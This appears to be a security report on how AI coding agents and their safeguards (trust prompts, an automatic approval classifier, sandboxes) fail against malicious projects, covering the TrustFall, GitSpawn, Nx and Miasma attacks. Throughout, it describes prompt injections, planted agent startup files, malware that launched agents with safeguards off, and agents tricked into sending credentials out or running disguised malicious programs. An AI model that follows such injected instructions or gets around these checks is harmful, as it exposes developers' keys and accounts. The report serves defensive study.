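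Losing the middle answer may matter more than losing the warning. A candidate who wanted an agent to check a recruiter's test for malware could have left the project's servers off with the old prompt, but with the new one, accepting the agent's help in that folder also starts the servers. As with GitSpawn, the agent adds the most risk for careful developers like this candidate.

### Later changes and precautions

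As of November 2026, the Anthropic manual describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers in interactive sessions. That prompt alone doesn't stop TrustFall, which works by building the approval into the project in advance.

Automated runs load the servers without asking, because nobody is there to answer. Utevsky demonstrated this on a test project whose build system ran Claude Code. A malicious server sent all of the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. The attack mainly threatens maintainers who let an agent work automatically on pull requests from strangers.

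Anthropic has tightened some related settings. According to its settings guide, a project can no longer turn on bypass mode as of version 2.1.257. A project's rules for allowing actions take effect only after the developer trusts the folder, but its rules for forbidding actions apply immediately. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic also made one of Claude Code's review commands check for trust before running Git. This may be the command in which Manifold found its second GitSpawn flaw, though Anthropic doesn't mention that flaw.

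Developers can protect themselves by reading a project's server definitions and agent settings before starting the agent, as Utevsky recommends. They can also start a Claude Code session that ignores the project's settings.

A more lasting option is a managed settings file. Companies use these files to enforce policies, but developers can also create one on their own machines. It takes priority over every file in a project, so if it has a rule that stops projects from approving their own servers, a stranger's project can't override it. Ordinary personal settings are a weaker defence, because Claude Code usually gives a project's settings priority over them.

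### How people answer prompts about single commands

After a developer trusts a folder, Claude Code in manual mode still asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. According to the Anthropic security guide, it runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, such as listing files or checking Git's status, but GitSpawn showed that a status check can start a program.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve most of them, and neither figure proves that people are careless.

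Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw a command they should have rejected. The automatic check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the check allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Many users also write rules that remove the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which gives an agent almost as much freedom.

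Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, in which they let the agent work and step in when it goes off course. This could work well when an agent gradually misunderstands a task, but it is much less useful against a malicious program that can steal a password in a second.

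Anthropic has an interest in these figures, but Wu and colleagues' survey of developers points the same way.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't protect a developer if the prompt is wrong or incomplete. In July 2026, researchers described GhostApproval, in which agents' approval prompts misdescribed the file an action would affect. Utevsky mentions a link that opened Cursor's prompt for installing an MCP server, with the command scrolled out of view. Claude Code has since stopped letting users approve a previously blocked action if they can't read all of it, for example because the terminal window is too short.

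### How automatic review works

Auto mode's classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but usually not file reads, searches or edits to files inside the project.

The review has two stages. In the first, a model quickly allows or blocks the action, and blocks it if the case is unclear. A second, slower stage runs only if the first blocks the action. It reasons about the action and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if the run is automated.

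The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, the contents of files the agent has read or the output of commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor an attacker's text can persuade the classifier to approve something. A separate check scans what the agent reads for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

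Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

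The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. As with the trust prompt, general agreement was treated as consent to something more specific.

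Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every command carefully.

### Later tests of automatic review

After these measurements, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had worked on.

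Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In bypass mode, where no classifier reviewed the models' actions, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The test provides little evidence about how much protection automatic review adds, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it.

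Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. A model also judged how harmful the actions were.

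### What automatic review misses in an untrusted project

An untrusted project poses a different problem, because the dangerous command can be the one the user asked for. By default, the classifier trusts the repository the user is working in and lets the agent install the packages that the project lists. It has a rule against running code from outside repositories, but it trusts a stranger's project if the developer opens it as the working folder.

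The classifier would therefore probably allow the usual test command in one of Zhu and colleagues' poisoned projects, since it wouldn't see the malicious code in the test files. It might also allow an ordinary installation from a dependency list that contains an untrusted registry's address. It would never review TrustFall's server, because the harness starts the server without any action by the agent. Anthropic's published error rates don't cover these cases.

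Automatic review is more likely to stop hidden instructions like those in the coding test that Mitiga described, because the classifier's rules forbid searching for credentials and sending them to an outside service.

An attacker can also persuade the user to give the agent a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A fake recruiter could send candidates a similar prompt along with the coding test.

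A check based on the user's wishes is weak against this trick because the user really did submit the request. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, nevertheless recommended using the feature in isolated environments, where a wrongly approved command can do less damage.

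## A worm that plants startup files for coding agents

GitSpawn and TrustFall were demonstrations by researchers, but in mid-2026 criminals planted startup files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor in more than a hundred GitHub repositories. They used a worm called Miasma, which stole developers' credentials and used them to infect other projects. Many of these projects were legitimate and developers had good reason to trust them, unlike a fake recruiter's test, which is malicious from the start.

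### The Nx attack of August 2025

An earlier attack, on the JavaScript build tool Nx, had also used coding agents, but to search for secrets rather than to start malware. Nx has millions of weekly downloads, according to Snyk. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* traces the attack to a flaw in the project's automated build system. The flaw gave an attacker the token for publishing Nx packages on npm, a string of characters that lets a program act on behalf of an account. The malicious versions appeared on 26 August and stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity.

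The malware started from an install script, so it didn't need an agent to launch it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it often ran through the Nx extension for VS Code. Once running, it looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q command-line agent. It started them with their safeguards switched off and told them to search the disk for sensitive files. The malware then put the stolen data in new public repositories in the victim's GitHub account.

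The agents were of limited use to the attackers. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the prompts were not very effective and that results depended on whether the victim had Claude or Gemini installed. Models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so this part of the malware often failed. When it failed, the agent may have refused, or it may have tried to comply and returned something the malware couldn't use.

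The attack still did great damage, because ordinary code in the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and wallet files by itself. The Hacker News reports an early count of 1,346 repositories of stolen data and 2,349 distinct secrets. On 28 August the attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to GitGuardian (2025). *Miasma Worm*, a later analysis by SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages, gives totals of 2,180 compromised accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories.

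A developer with no AI tools installed would have lost the same tokens and keys. The malware already had the developer's permissions, so the agents gave it no extra access. At most, the agents could have found secrets in places the malware's author hadn't thought to list.

### How Miasma entered Red Hat's packages

The software company Red Hat was an early victim of Miasma. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) explains that a VS Code extension containing malware compromised a GitHub account. On 29 May 2026, attackers used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's projects. They also altered configuration files to infect the computers of other developers who opened the project folders.

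Socura, a security company, says the attackers' changes started a small job in the automated build system. The job requested temporary permission to publish on npm, then published 32 malicious packages. Many projects have adopted temporary permissions because a permanent publishing token is easy to steal and reuse. Temporary permissions didn't help here because the attackers controlled the process that requested them.

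Red Hat doesn't name the extension. Socura describes a malicious version of the Nx extension that reached about 6,000 developers' computers through VS Code's automatic updates, but nobody has confirmed that this was the extension on the Red Hat developer's machine.

The packages were parts of a web interface for Red Hat's cloud services. Red Hat found no product that contained a malicious version, and it closed the incident on 17 June.

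### From packages to source code

On 3 June the attackers launched two attacks at once. In one, which didn't involve agents, they published malicious versions of 57 more npm packages that ran the malware during installation. According to StepSecurity (2026), these packages used a small build file instead of an install script, so most tools that look for suspicious install scripts missed them.

The other part bypassed the package registry. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes how the attackers changed the source code of projects on GitHub directly. They hit five projects belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu within 49 seconds, which suggests they used a script. The largest was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on websites. The attackers presented the change as a routine update of the project's dependencies. Instead,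 it added the malware in a single 4.3-megabyte file and altered or added five small files that could start it.

Downloading such a project was safe, because the malware ran only when a developer used one of the tools for which the attackers had prepared a startup file. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven such tools across the whole campaign.

| Tool | What started the malware | Needed an agent |
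|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Starting a session in the project | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Starting a session in the project | Yes |
| Cursor | The agent following a rule in the project | Yes |
| VS Code | Opening the folder | No |
| npm | Running the project's tests | No |
| Composer (for PHP) and Bundler (for Ruby) | Installing dependencies | No |

The files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI used hooks, so the harness started the malware without input from the model. The Cursor file used an indirect prompt injection that presented running the malware as a necessary project setup step, so it worked only if the model followed the instruction.

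### What it stole and how it spread

Once running, Miasma searched for credentials for GitHub, npm and the large cloud services. According to Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, the version in Red Hat's packages also looked for SSH keys, tokens for publishing on PyPI, and the keys developers use to sign their work. Miasma uploaded what it found to public repositories in accounts the attackers had created. Stolen tokens then gave it access to more projects. One of the repositories for stolen data appeared about 25 seconds before the first change to Florescu's code.

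The worm disguised its changes. On the main branch of Florescu's projects, it made the change appear to come from GitHub's own automation. It also infected less active branches (parallel versions of a project's code), where it used the maintainer's name and a false date, sometimes years in the past. SafeDep later catalogued 808 commits that had introduced the malware, all but three under a real maintainer's name.

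Such disguises made the worm hard to remove. The maintainers of one project, a set of installation files for the testing platform MeterSphere, cleaned its main branch on 8 June, but three days later the malware was still on three other branches. Florescu advises maintainers to search every branch for the malware's file and not to rely on the name attached to a change.

### How many projects were infected

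The worm compromised 89 npm packages between 29 May and 3 June, including 32 from Red Hat. SafeDep searched GitHub for the startup files and published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub separately disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

When SafeDep rechecked its list on 11 June, 86 of the 123 repositories still contained the malware, 21 were clean and 16 were no longer public. A new search found another 37 infected repositories, which brought the number of public infected repositories back to 123, across 56 accounts. In total, the two searches found 160 infected repositories. The true number is higher because GitHub's code search covers only main branches.

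Most of the remaining victims were individuals and small teams. The victims included students on a software course at the University of Chile, a Nigerian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. SafeDep says that almost all the cleaned projects had a security team, but its own examples include Florescu's, which he cleaned himself in an afternoon. GitHub's automatic systems had suspended his account on 4 June, so he couldn't remove the malware until GitHub restored the account four days later.

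None of these figures is a count of people whose computers ran the malware. The attackers' accounts held more than 400 repositories of stolen data, but several could have come from one victim. Many of the infected projects were small and may have had few visitors during those days.

### Whether a startup file infected anyone

No public report identifies a developer whom Miasma infected through an agent's startup file. The best-documented cases began in other ways. The Red Hat case began with an editor extension, and Constantin says attackers changed Microsoft's repositories using credentials they had obtained earlier.

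Florescu's case is the clearest, because GitHub examined its logs for him. Florescu (2026), *Miasma worm, Part 2*, reports that the attackers used a token he had created on 17 January. He had reinstalled both of his computers from scratch in mid-May, but reinstalling doesn't cancel GitHub tokens. He suspects, but can't prove, that a malicious dependency stole the token during an earlier attack on the TanStack packages, which he used in one of his projects.

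Florescu also writes that the attack used AI coding agents to execute its code, which describes what the files in his projects could have done to visitors. His own loss came from a stolen token, which the thief could use without his computer or his agent.

The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that the startup files failed. GitHub's logs can show where someone used a token but not how they stole it, and a developer who lost a token through a startup file might never find out. Tokens used on 3 June also came from earlier infections, so any victims of files planted that day would have come later. However, the version of the worm in Red Hat's packages had already planted files for Claude Code and VS Code, so some of the later infections could have come from those files.

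Criminals used agents' startup files in a real campaign. Red Hat confirmed in its investigation that they altered configuration files to infect other developers, and Florescu found the files in his own projects.

### What an agent added for visitors

Using an agent made no difference to a developer who ran an infected project's tests, because the attackers had replaced the test command itself.

Someone who only wanted to read the code could have started the malware by starting Claude Code in the folder. Opening the folder in VS Code, the most common editor, no longer ran automatic tasks by default after Microsoft's change in February. The hooks thus gave the attackers a replacement for those tasks. Cursor users may have faced both dangers, since Cursor can also run VS Code's tasks.

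A trust prompt would have given a first-time visitor a chance to refuse, but it offers much less protection to a regular contributor. Harnesses usually ask once per folder, so a contributor who had trusted mantine-datatable in April and downloaded the latest changes in June might not have been asked again. Even a contributor who did see the prompt would have had good reason to accept it, because they knew the project and its author. The useful precaution for regular contributors is to check the hidden folders of agents and editors for unexpected changes before starting a session. Maintainers can help by requiring signed commits, which Florescu now does.

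### Google's warning

On 8 September 2026 Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a report on how attackers use and target AI. In *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Coker (2026) reports a warning from Google's researchers that AI coding tools have become a primary target. They link the tools to several large attacks on software suppliers in 2025 and early 2026. One reason they give is that developers now use many new open-source components made for AI, such as MCP servers. They also think AI has sped up programming and so has probably reduced the attention developers pay to dependencies.

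Much of the warning is based on the activities of one criminal group, which Google calls UNC6780 or TeamPCP. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) lists its main attacks. In March the group published the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It then attacked packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, released altered copies of MCP servers, and added malicious code to GitHub repositories that coding agents download. Its malware, Dustmaker, places files in the hidden project folders of Claude Code and Cursor, where developers are unlikely to notice them. The group also steals credentials for AI services and sells them to other criminals.

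Of these incidents, only the files in agents' folders, and perhaps the repositories meant for agents to download, suggest that using a coding agent exposes a developer to an attack they would otherwise have escaped. A malicious version of LiteLLM, a package for people who build AI software, harms anyone who installs it, with or without an agent. The theft of credentials for AI services shows that such accounts are valuable.

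Google's evidence may also overlap with the evidence from Miasma. Red Hat treats Miasma and an earlier worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, as the same malware kit, and Dataminr (2026) attributes Mini Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP. But Mini Shai-Hulud's code was public before the June attacks, so another group could have carried them out. Dustmaker and Miasma behave alike, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent trends without knowing how they are related.

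Some of the malicious files contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the attackers included these so that AI security scanners would refuse to process the files and miss the malicious code. If an agent checking a project for malware refuses to read part of it, the refusal is therefore a warning sign.

Google expects other criminals to copy these methods. They have the means, because on 9 June an unknown person published what they said was the complete Miasma toolkit, which can target 15 coding agents, according to Dataminr. Attackers also still use older methods. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how such worms were still spreading through install scripts in October.

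### The companies that publicise these attacks

Most of the public information about Miasma and Nx comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. SafeDep makes tools that monitor coding agents and block malicious packages. Google's report has a link for booking a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service. These companies have little reason to invent an attack, since competitors would soon expose them, but they benefit from making one seem new and urgent.

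SafeDep's articles are inconsistent about whether the startup files need the developer's approval to run. The first said that opening an infected project in VS Code or Claude Code ran the malware with no further interaction. Another, published the next day, said that most such files work only after the developer has accepted a trust prompt. The follow-up of 11 June again said that no interaction was necessary. Neither article that claimed automatic infection mentions Microsoft's change to VS Code. SafeDep also concluded from the 123 infected repositories that most of the software world had failed to adapt, but that conclusion doesn't follow from a list that includes only victims.

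The malware's several names can also make the threat seem larger than it is, because readers could easily mistake them for separate campaigns. Reports call the same or closely related malware Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Dustmaker, and StepSecurity gave one of its installation tricks its own name.

Victims also have interests. Red Hat emphasises in its report that customers were safe, as one would expect from a company protecting its reputation. Florescu had no product to sell, but he was angry with GitHub and wanted his account back. He suspects that publicity helped him get it back, but can't prove it.

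The central facts don't depend on any one source. The altered files were in public repositories where anyone could inspect them, and Florescu, SafeDep and Red Hat reached compatible conclusions from different evidence. How much danger the agents' startup files posed to visitors is less certain, because the evidence is mostly security companies' descriptions of what the files could do.

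## Running the agent in a sandbox or a disposable machine

Miasma could steal so much because it ran with all the rights of the developer who started it. Isolation takes most of those rights away before anything runs. It limits which files malicious code can read and change, which addresses the code can contact and, on a disposable machine, how long the code lasts, but it doesn't make the code less likely to run.

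Isolation has to restrict both files and the network to prevent theft. Anthropic points out that code with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, and that code that can change any file could tamper with the system to gain network access.

### Four kinds of isolation

A harness's built-in sandbox uses operating system features to restrict the agent's commands and any programs those commands start. The commands can usually change files only in the project and a temporary folder, but in several products they can still read the rest of the disk, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code runs hooks, MCP servers and the agent's own file and web tools outside the sandbox, so the sandbox wouldn't restrict programs that the harness starts by itself.

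A container gives programs their own view of the files and the network, but they still use the computer's own kernel, the core of its operating system. Code inside can reach the folders and credentials the developer has made available, and usually the whole internet unless someone adds a firewall. A container can hold the entire agent, which is one of the options Anthropic recommends to users who want hooks, MCP servers and the agent's own tools behind the same boundary.

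The agent's own login is often inside the container too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for Codex, warns that if a user turns off Codex's sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI advises turning off the sandbox there only with trusted repositories. Projects can also include their own container definitions, and a developer shouldn't rely on one that a stranger wrote.

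A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts a stronger barrier between malicious code and the developer's computer. Docker sells small virtual machines for coding agents. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, these machines block all outgoing web traffic except to addresses allowed by a rule. When a user signs in to the coding agent Cursor, Docker keeps the login on the host computer instead of storing it in the virtual machine.

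By default, an agent in Docker's sandbox works directly on the developer's copy of the project, and its changes appear on the host immediately. Malicious code in the virtual machine could therefore alter the project's startup files and take effect on the host when the developer next opens the folder there, although Docker says there is "no path back to the host". Docker also has a mode in which the agent works on a clone of the project, which is the better choice for a stranger's code.

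A cloud workspace runs the agent on a vendor's computer, where it can't reach files on the developer's laptop. It can still reach the project, any secrets the developer has added, and the internet if the settings allow it. GitHub (2026) introduced temporary Linux workspaces for Copilot in June as a public preview. When a user stops a session, GitHub saves a snapshot of the workspace, and deleting the session removes both the workspace and the snapshot. Codex's cloud version first installs the dependencies, with access to the network and the user's secrets. It then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from a malicious install script, which would run while the secrets are still available. A developer who opens a stranger's project this way should leave the secrets out.

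### What the main agents do by default

The table shows the settings of five agents that run on the developer's own computer. It draws on the vendors' manuals as of October or November 2026 for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, and as of June for Codex. The entry for Gemini CLI's network access applies to macOS.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default | Files outside the project that commands can read in the sandbox | Addresses that commands can contact in the sandbox |
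|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Nearly all, including credential files | None until the user or the automatic check approves them |
| Codex CLI | Yes | Nearly all, unless the user adds a rule | None |
| Cursor | Yes | Nearly all | Nearly 100 listed domains |
| Copilot CLI | No | Mainly developer tools' settings, including registry tokens | All |
| Gemini CLI | No | Nearly all | All |

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor by default runs known-safe actions immediately, other commands in the sandbox where possible, and the rest after an automatic review. Since 1 October, users have been able to make Cursor ask before it reads files outside the project. OpenAI suggests rules that stop Codex from reading files such as local secrets.

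Copilot's sandbox has the opposite weakness to Codex's. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, it restricts file access fairly tightly but allows internet access. It also lets commands read the tokens that package managers store, so installations work. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default that mainly prevents changes outside the project. Neither default would reliably stop malware that only copies credentials.

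If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, while Copilot's commands fail. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox can't start unless the user works inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. A developer who has turned on Claude Code's sandbox should therefore check that it is working before opening a stranger's project.

### NCC Group's review

NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the controls in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they stood in May 2026. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) aimed to distinguish behaviour the vendors intend from flaws they would fix. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, reported the paper's publication on 10 July.

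According to Plaskett, vendors generally hold developers responsible for what a project's settings do once they trust the folder, as Anthropic did over TrustFall. Vendors do accept responsibility for protecting files outside the project and for making their sandboxes and network limits work. So a developer who trusts the wrong folder can expect more protection from the sandbox than from the trust prompt.

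Researchers have found ways out of the sandboxes of all three products. Plaskett lists six such flaws, which the vendors have addressed. Flaws found in one agent often turned up in another because the products have similar designs.

Plaskett also tried to get agents to run harmful programs. The models often recognised an attack when its code was readable, and disguising the code made them more suspicious. But when the attack was a compiled program that seemed to be part of the project's build, the agent ran it and gave the attacker remote control. Plaskett concludes that developers should not treat the model as a firm security boundary, and that the harness has to contain whatever the model does. This matters for a recruiter's test because the attacker controls the build and can make a harmful step look routine.

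The testing was limited, and Plaskett gives no success rates. The paper is mostly a guide to the products' controls and known flaws. It focuses on attacks that run code rather than on data theft, and it leaves out MCP servers and extensions, so it provides little evidence about how often a sandbox would stop an attacker from stealing a key.

### One job test in four places

Suppose a recruiter sends a candidate a project containing a package script that runs during installation. The script looks for SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens and sends them to an attacker's server. The candidate asks an agent to install the project, and the agent doesn't notice the script.

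On an unprotected laptop, the script can read everything the candidate can. It finds the keys and sends them within seconds. It can also install another program that keeps running after the candidate deletes the project.

A sandbox with open network access may stop that second program but not the theft. With Gemini CLI's default macOS settings, the script can read the keys and send them anywhere. Copilot's sandbox should stop the script from reading the SSH keys, since the candidate hasn't granted access to them. The script could still take the npm token, which a worm like Miasma could use to infect the candidate's own packages.

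Copilot gives programs in the sandbox a placeholder for the user's GitHub token, and a separate program outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to GitHub. The script can't steal the token, but it may be able to use the candidate's account while the session lasts. GitHub lets users turn this access off, which is safer when they're working on a stranger's project.

If the sandbox allows connections only to listed addresses, the script can read the keys but can't contact the attacker's server. Claude Code's list starts empty, and in manual mode Claude Code asks the candidate about each new address. The candidate therefore sees a request to contact an unknown server separately from the request to reach npm. This gives the candidate more information than a prompt that shows only the usual installation command, although an attacker could choose a harmless-sounding address.

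The list also has to exclude places where anyone can upload data. Cursor's default list includes GitHub and Google's cloud services, and Plaskett points out that an attacker can use such sites to send instructions and receive stolen data. Anthropic warns about GitHub for the same reason. Docker allows some broad groups of addresses by default and advises users to remove those they don't need. The malware in the Nx attack and the Miasma campaign uploaded stolen data to GitHub, so a list that allowed GitHub might have stopped the recruiter's script but not those uploads.

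On a disposable machine without credentials, the script still runs but finds no keys. Even with open network access, it can send little except the recruiter's own project and perhaps the agent's login. Deleting the machine also removes any program the script installed.

The candidate could still undo this protection by signing in to a personal account on the machine, or copying the finished project back to the laptop and running it there. It is safer to send the recruiter the finished test from the disposable machine, using an account made for the purpose. The machine also shouldn't have access to an employer's internal network, where malware could attack other computers.

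### Broken tools and exceptions

Isolation matters most during package installation, which is also when it causes the most trouble. Codex turns off network access by default, so a package manager can't download anything, and Codex asks the user for an exception. If the user agrees, the package's install scripts also get network access.

Many ordinary tools fail in a sandbox. Anthropic's manual lists Docker, most programs that connect to databases, and some ways of contacting GitHub from a Mac. On Linux, a program in the sandbox can't directly reach a test server already running on the same computer. Claude Code's sandbox requires two extra packages on Linux, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a change to their security settings. Copilot's local sandbox needs a recent version of Windows 11.

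Users turn off a sandbox when it interferes with their work. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In some, a sandbox had blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or using a graphics card. In 41, the sandbox was missing, switched off or ineffective. These numbers don't show how often sandboxes fail, because people rarely report one that works.

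Codex and Cursor offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and Claude Code may retry one there too. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves this retry. If a user's rules allow all npm commands, an installation that fails in the sandbox could therefore run outside it without a prompt.

Bypass mode weakens Claude Code's sandbox further. In this mode, sandboxed commands can contact any address unless the user has made the address list strict, and commands can be retried outside the sandbox without approval. The default settings leave the sandbox easy to get around, though a developer who turns on both may believe that it has replaced the prompts.

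A stranger's project can also include settings that loosen the sandbox. Cursor gives a project's sandbox settings priority over the user's own, except where a company policy or Cursor's built-in rules apply. Claude Code accepts some project settings that loosen the sandbox, including a list of commands to run outside it, though those commands still go through the normal approval process. It ignores these settings if a managed settings file forbids retries outside the sandbox. Without such a file, the developer should read the project's sandbox settings before starting the agent.

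Apart from safety, the main benefit for users is fewer interruptions. Anthropic promises "drastically fewer permission prompts", because Claude Code can automatically approve commands that run in the sandbox. People approve nearly all prompts anyway, so it is probably worth losing some of them to limit what commands can do.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user complained that Cursor had asked for approval to contact an address on its own default allowlist. A reply explained that the model requests network access in general and has no information about which addresses are on the list.

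### How much protection isolation provides

Zhong and colleagues' reports give some idea of the harm a typical sandbox still allows. In 58% of the 205 reports where they could tell what was affected, the damage was inside the project, which a sandbox normally leaves writable. Most of these reports concern agents' mistakes, not attacks. Damage to the project matters much more to a developer working on their own code than to someone trying a recruiter's test, who can delete the folder.

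Zhong and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, a file system called YoloFS. It keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and asks before the agent reads files that no rule covers. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three it didn't, but the user could still reject the changes. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed the user's attention less often.

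Reversing changes doesn't help once a key has left the computer. To prevent theft, YoloFS relies on prompts that ask the user's permission to read files, and the user may approve these prompts as readily as any others.

Zhu and colleagues' poisoned projects would be a good way to measure how well sandboxes protect against theft. Researchers could repeat the unrestricted runs with each product's default sandbox, and again after a simulated user has approved the usual exceptions, to see how much protection remains in normal use. The result with exceptions would be more useful, because an agent that can't install anything is safe but can't do much of a developer's work.

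### An isolated agent and a developer on a laptop

Having an agent run the recruiter's test on a disposable machine is almost certainly safer than having a developer install the project by hand on a laptop full of credentials. The attacker gets very little even if the agent misses the malicious script, whereas the developer has to notice it before running it.

A disposable machine provides this protection with or without an agent. A developer who works on one by hand is at least as safe, since the machine doesn't need to hold an agent's login. The machine also confines the programs that a harness starts when it opens a folder, whereas a built-in sandbox does not.

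Agents may still make isolation more common in practice. Cursor and Codex sandbox the agent's commands by default, while a command the developer types in an ordinary terminal runs with all the developer's permissions. If the script sends stolen keys only to the attacker's own server, Cursor's default sandbox would probably stop the theft when the agent runs the installation, but not when the developer does. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Copilot are off by default, so those agents don't have this advantage.

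Default settings give only a rough idea of how many developers use isolation. Claude Code was the most widely used agent in the JetBrains survey, so many developers probably run agents without a sandbox. Anthropic intends bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, and some bypass-mode sessions may well run in them, but its usage figures don't show how many. To find out, a survey would have to ask developers where their agent runs, which credentials it can reach there, and whether they do anything different with a stranger's project.
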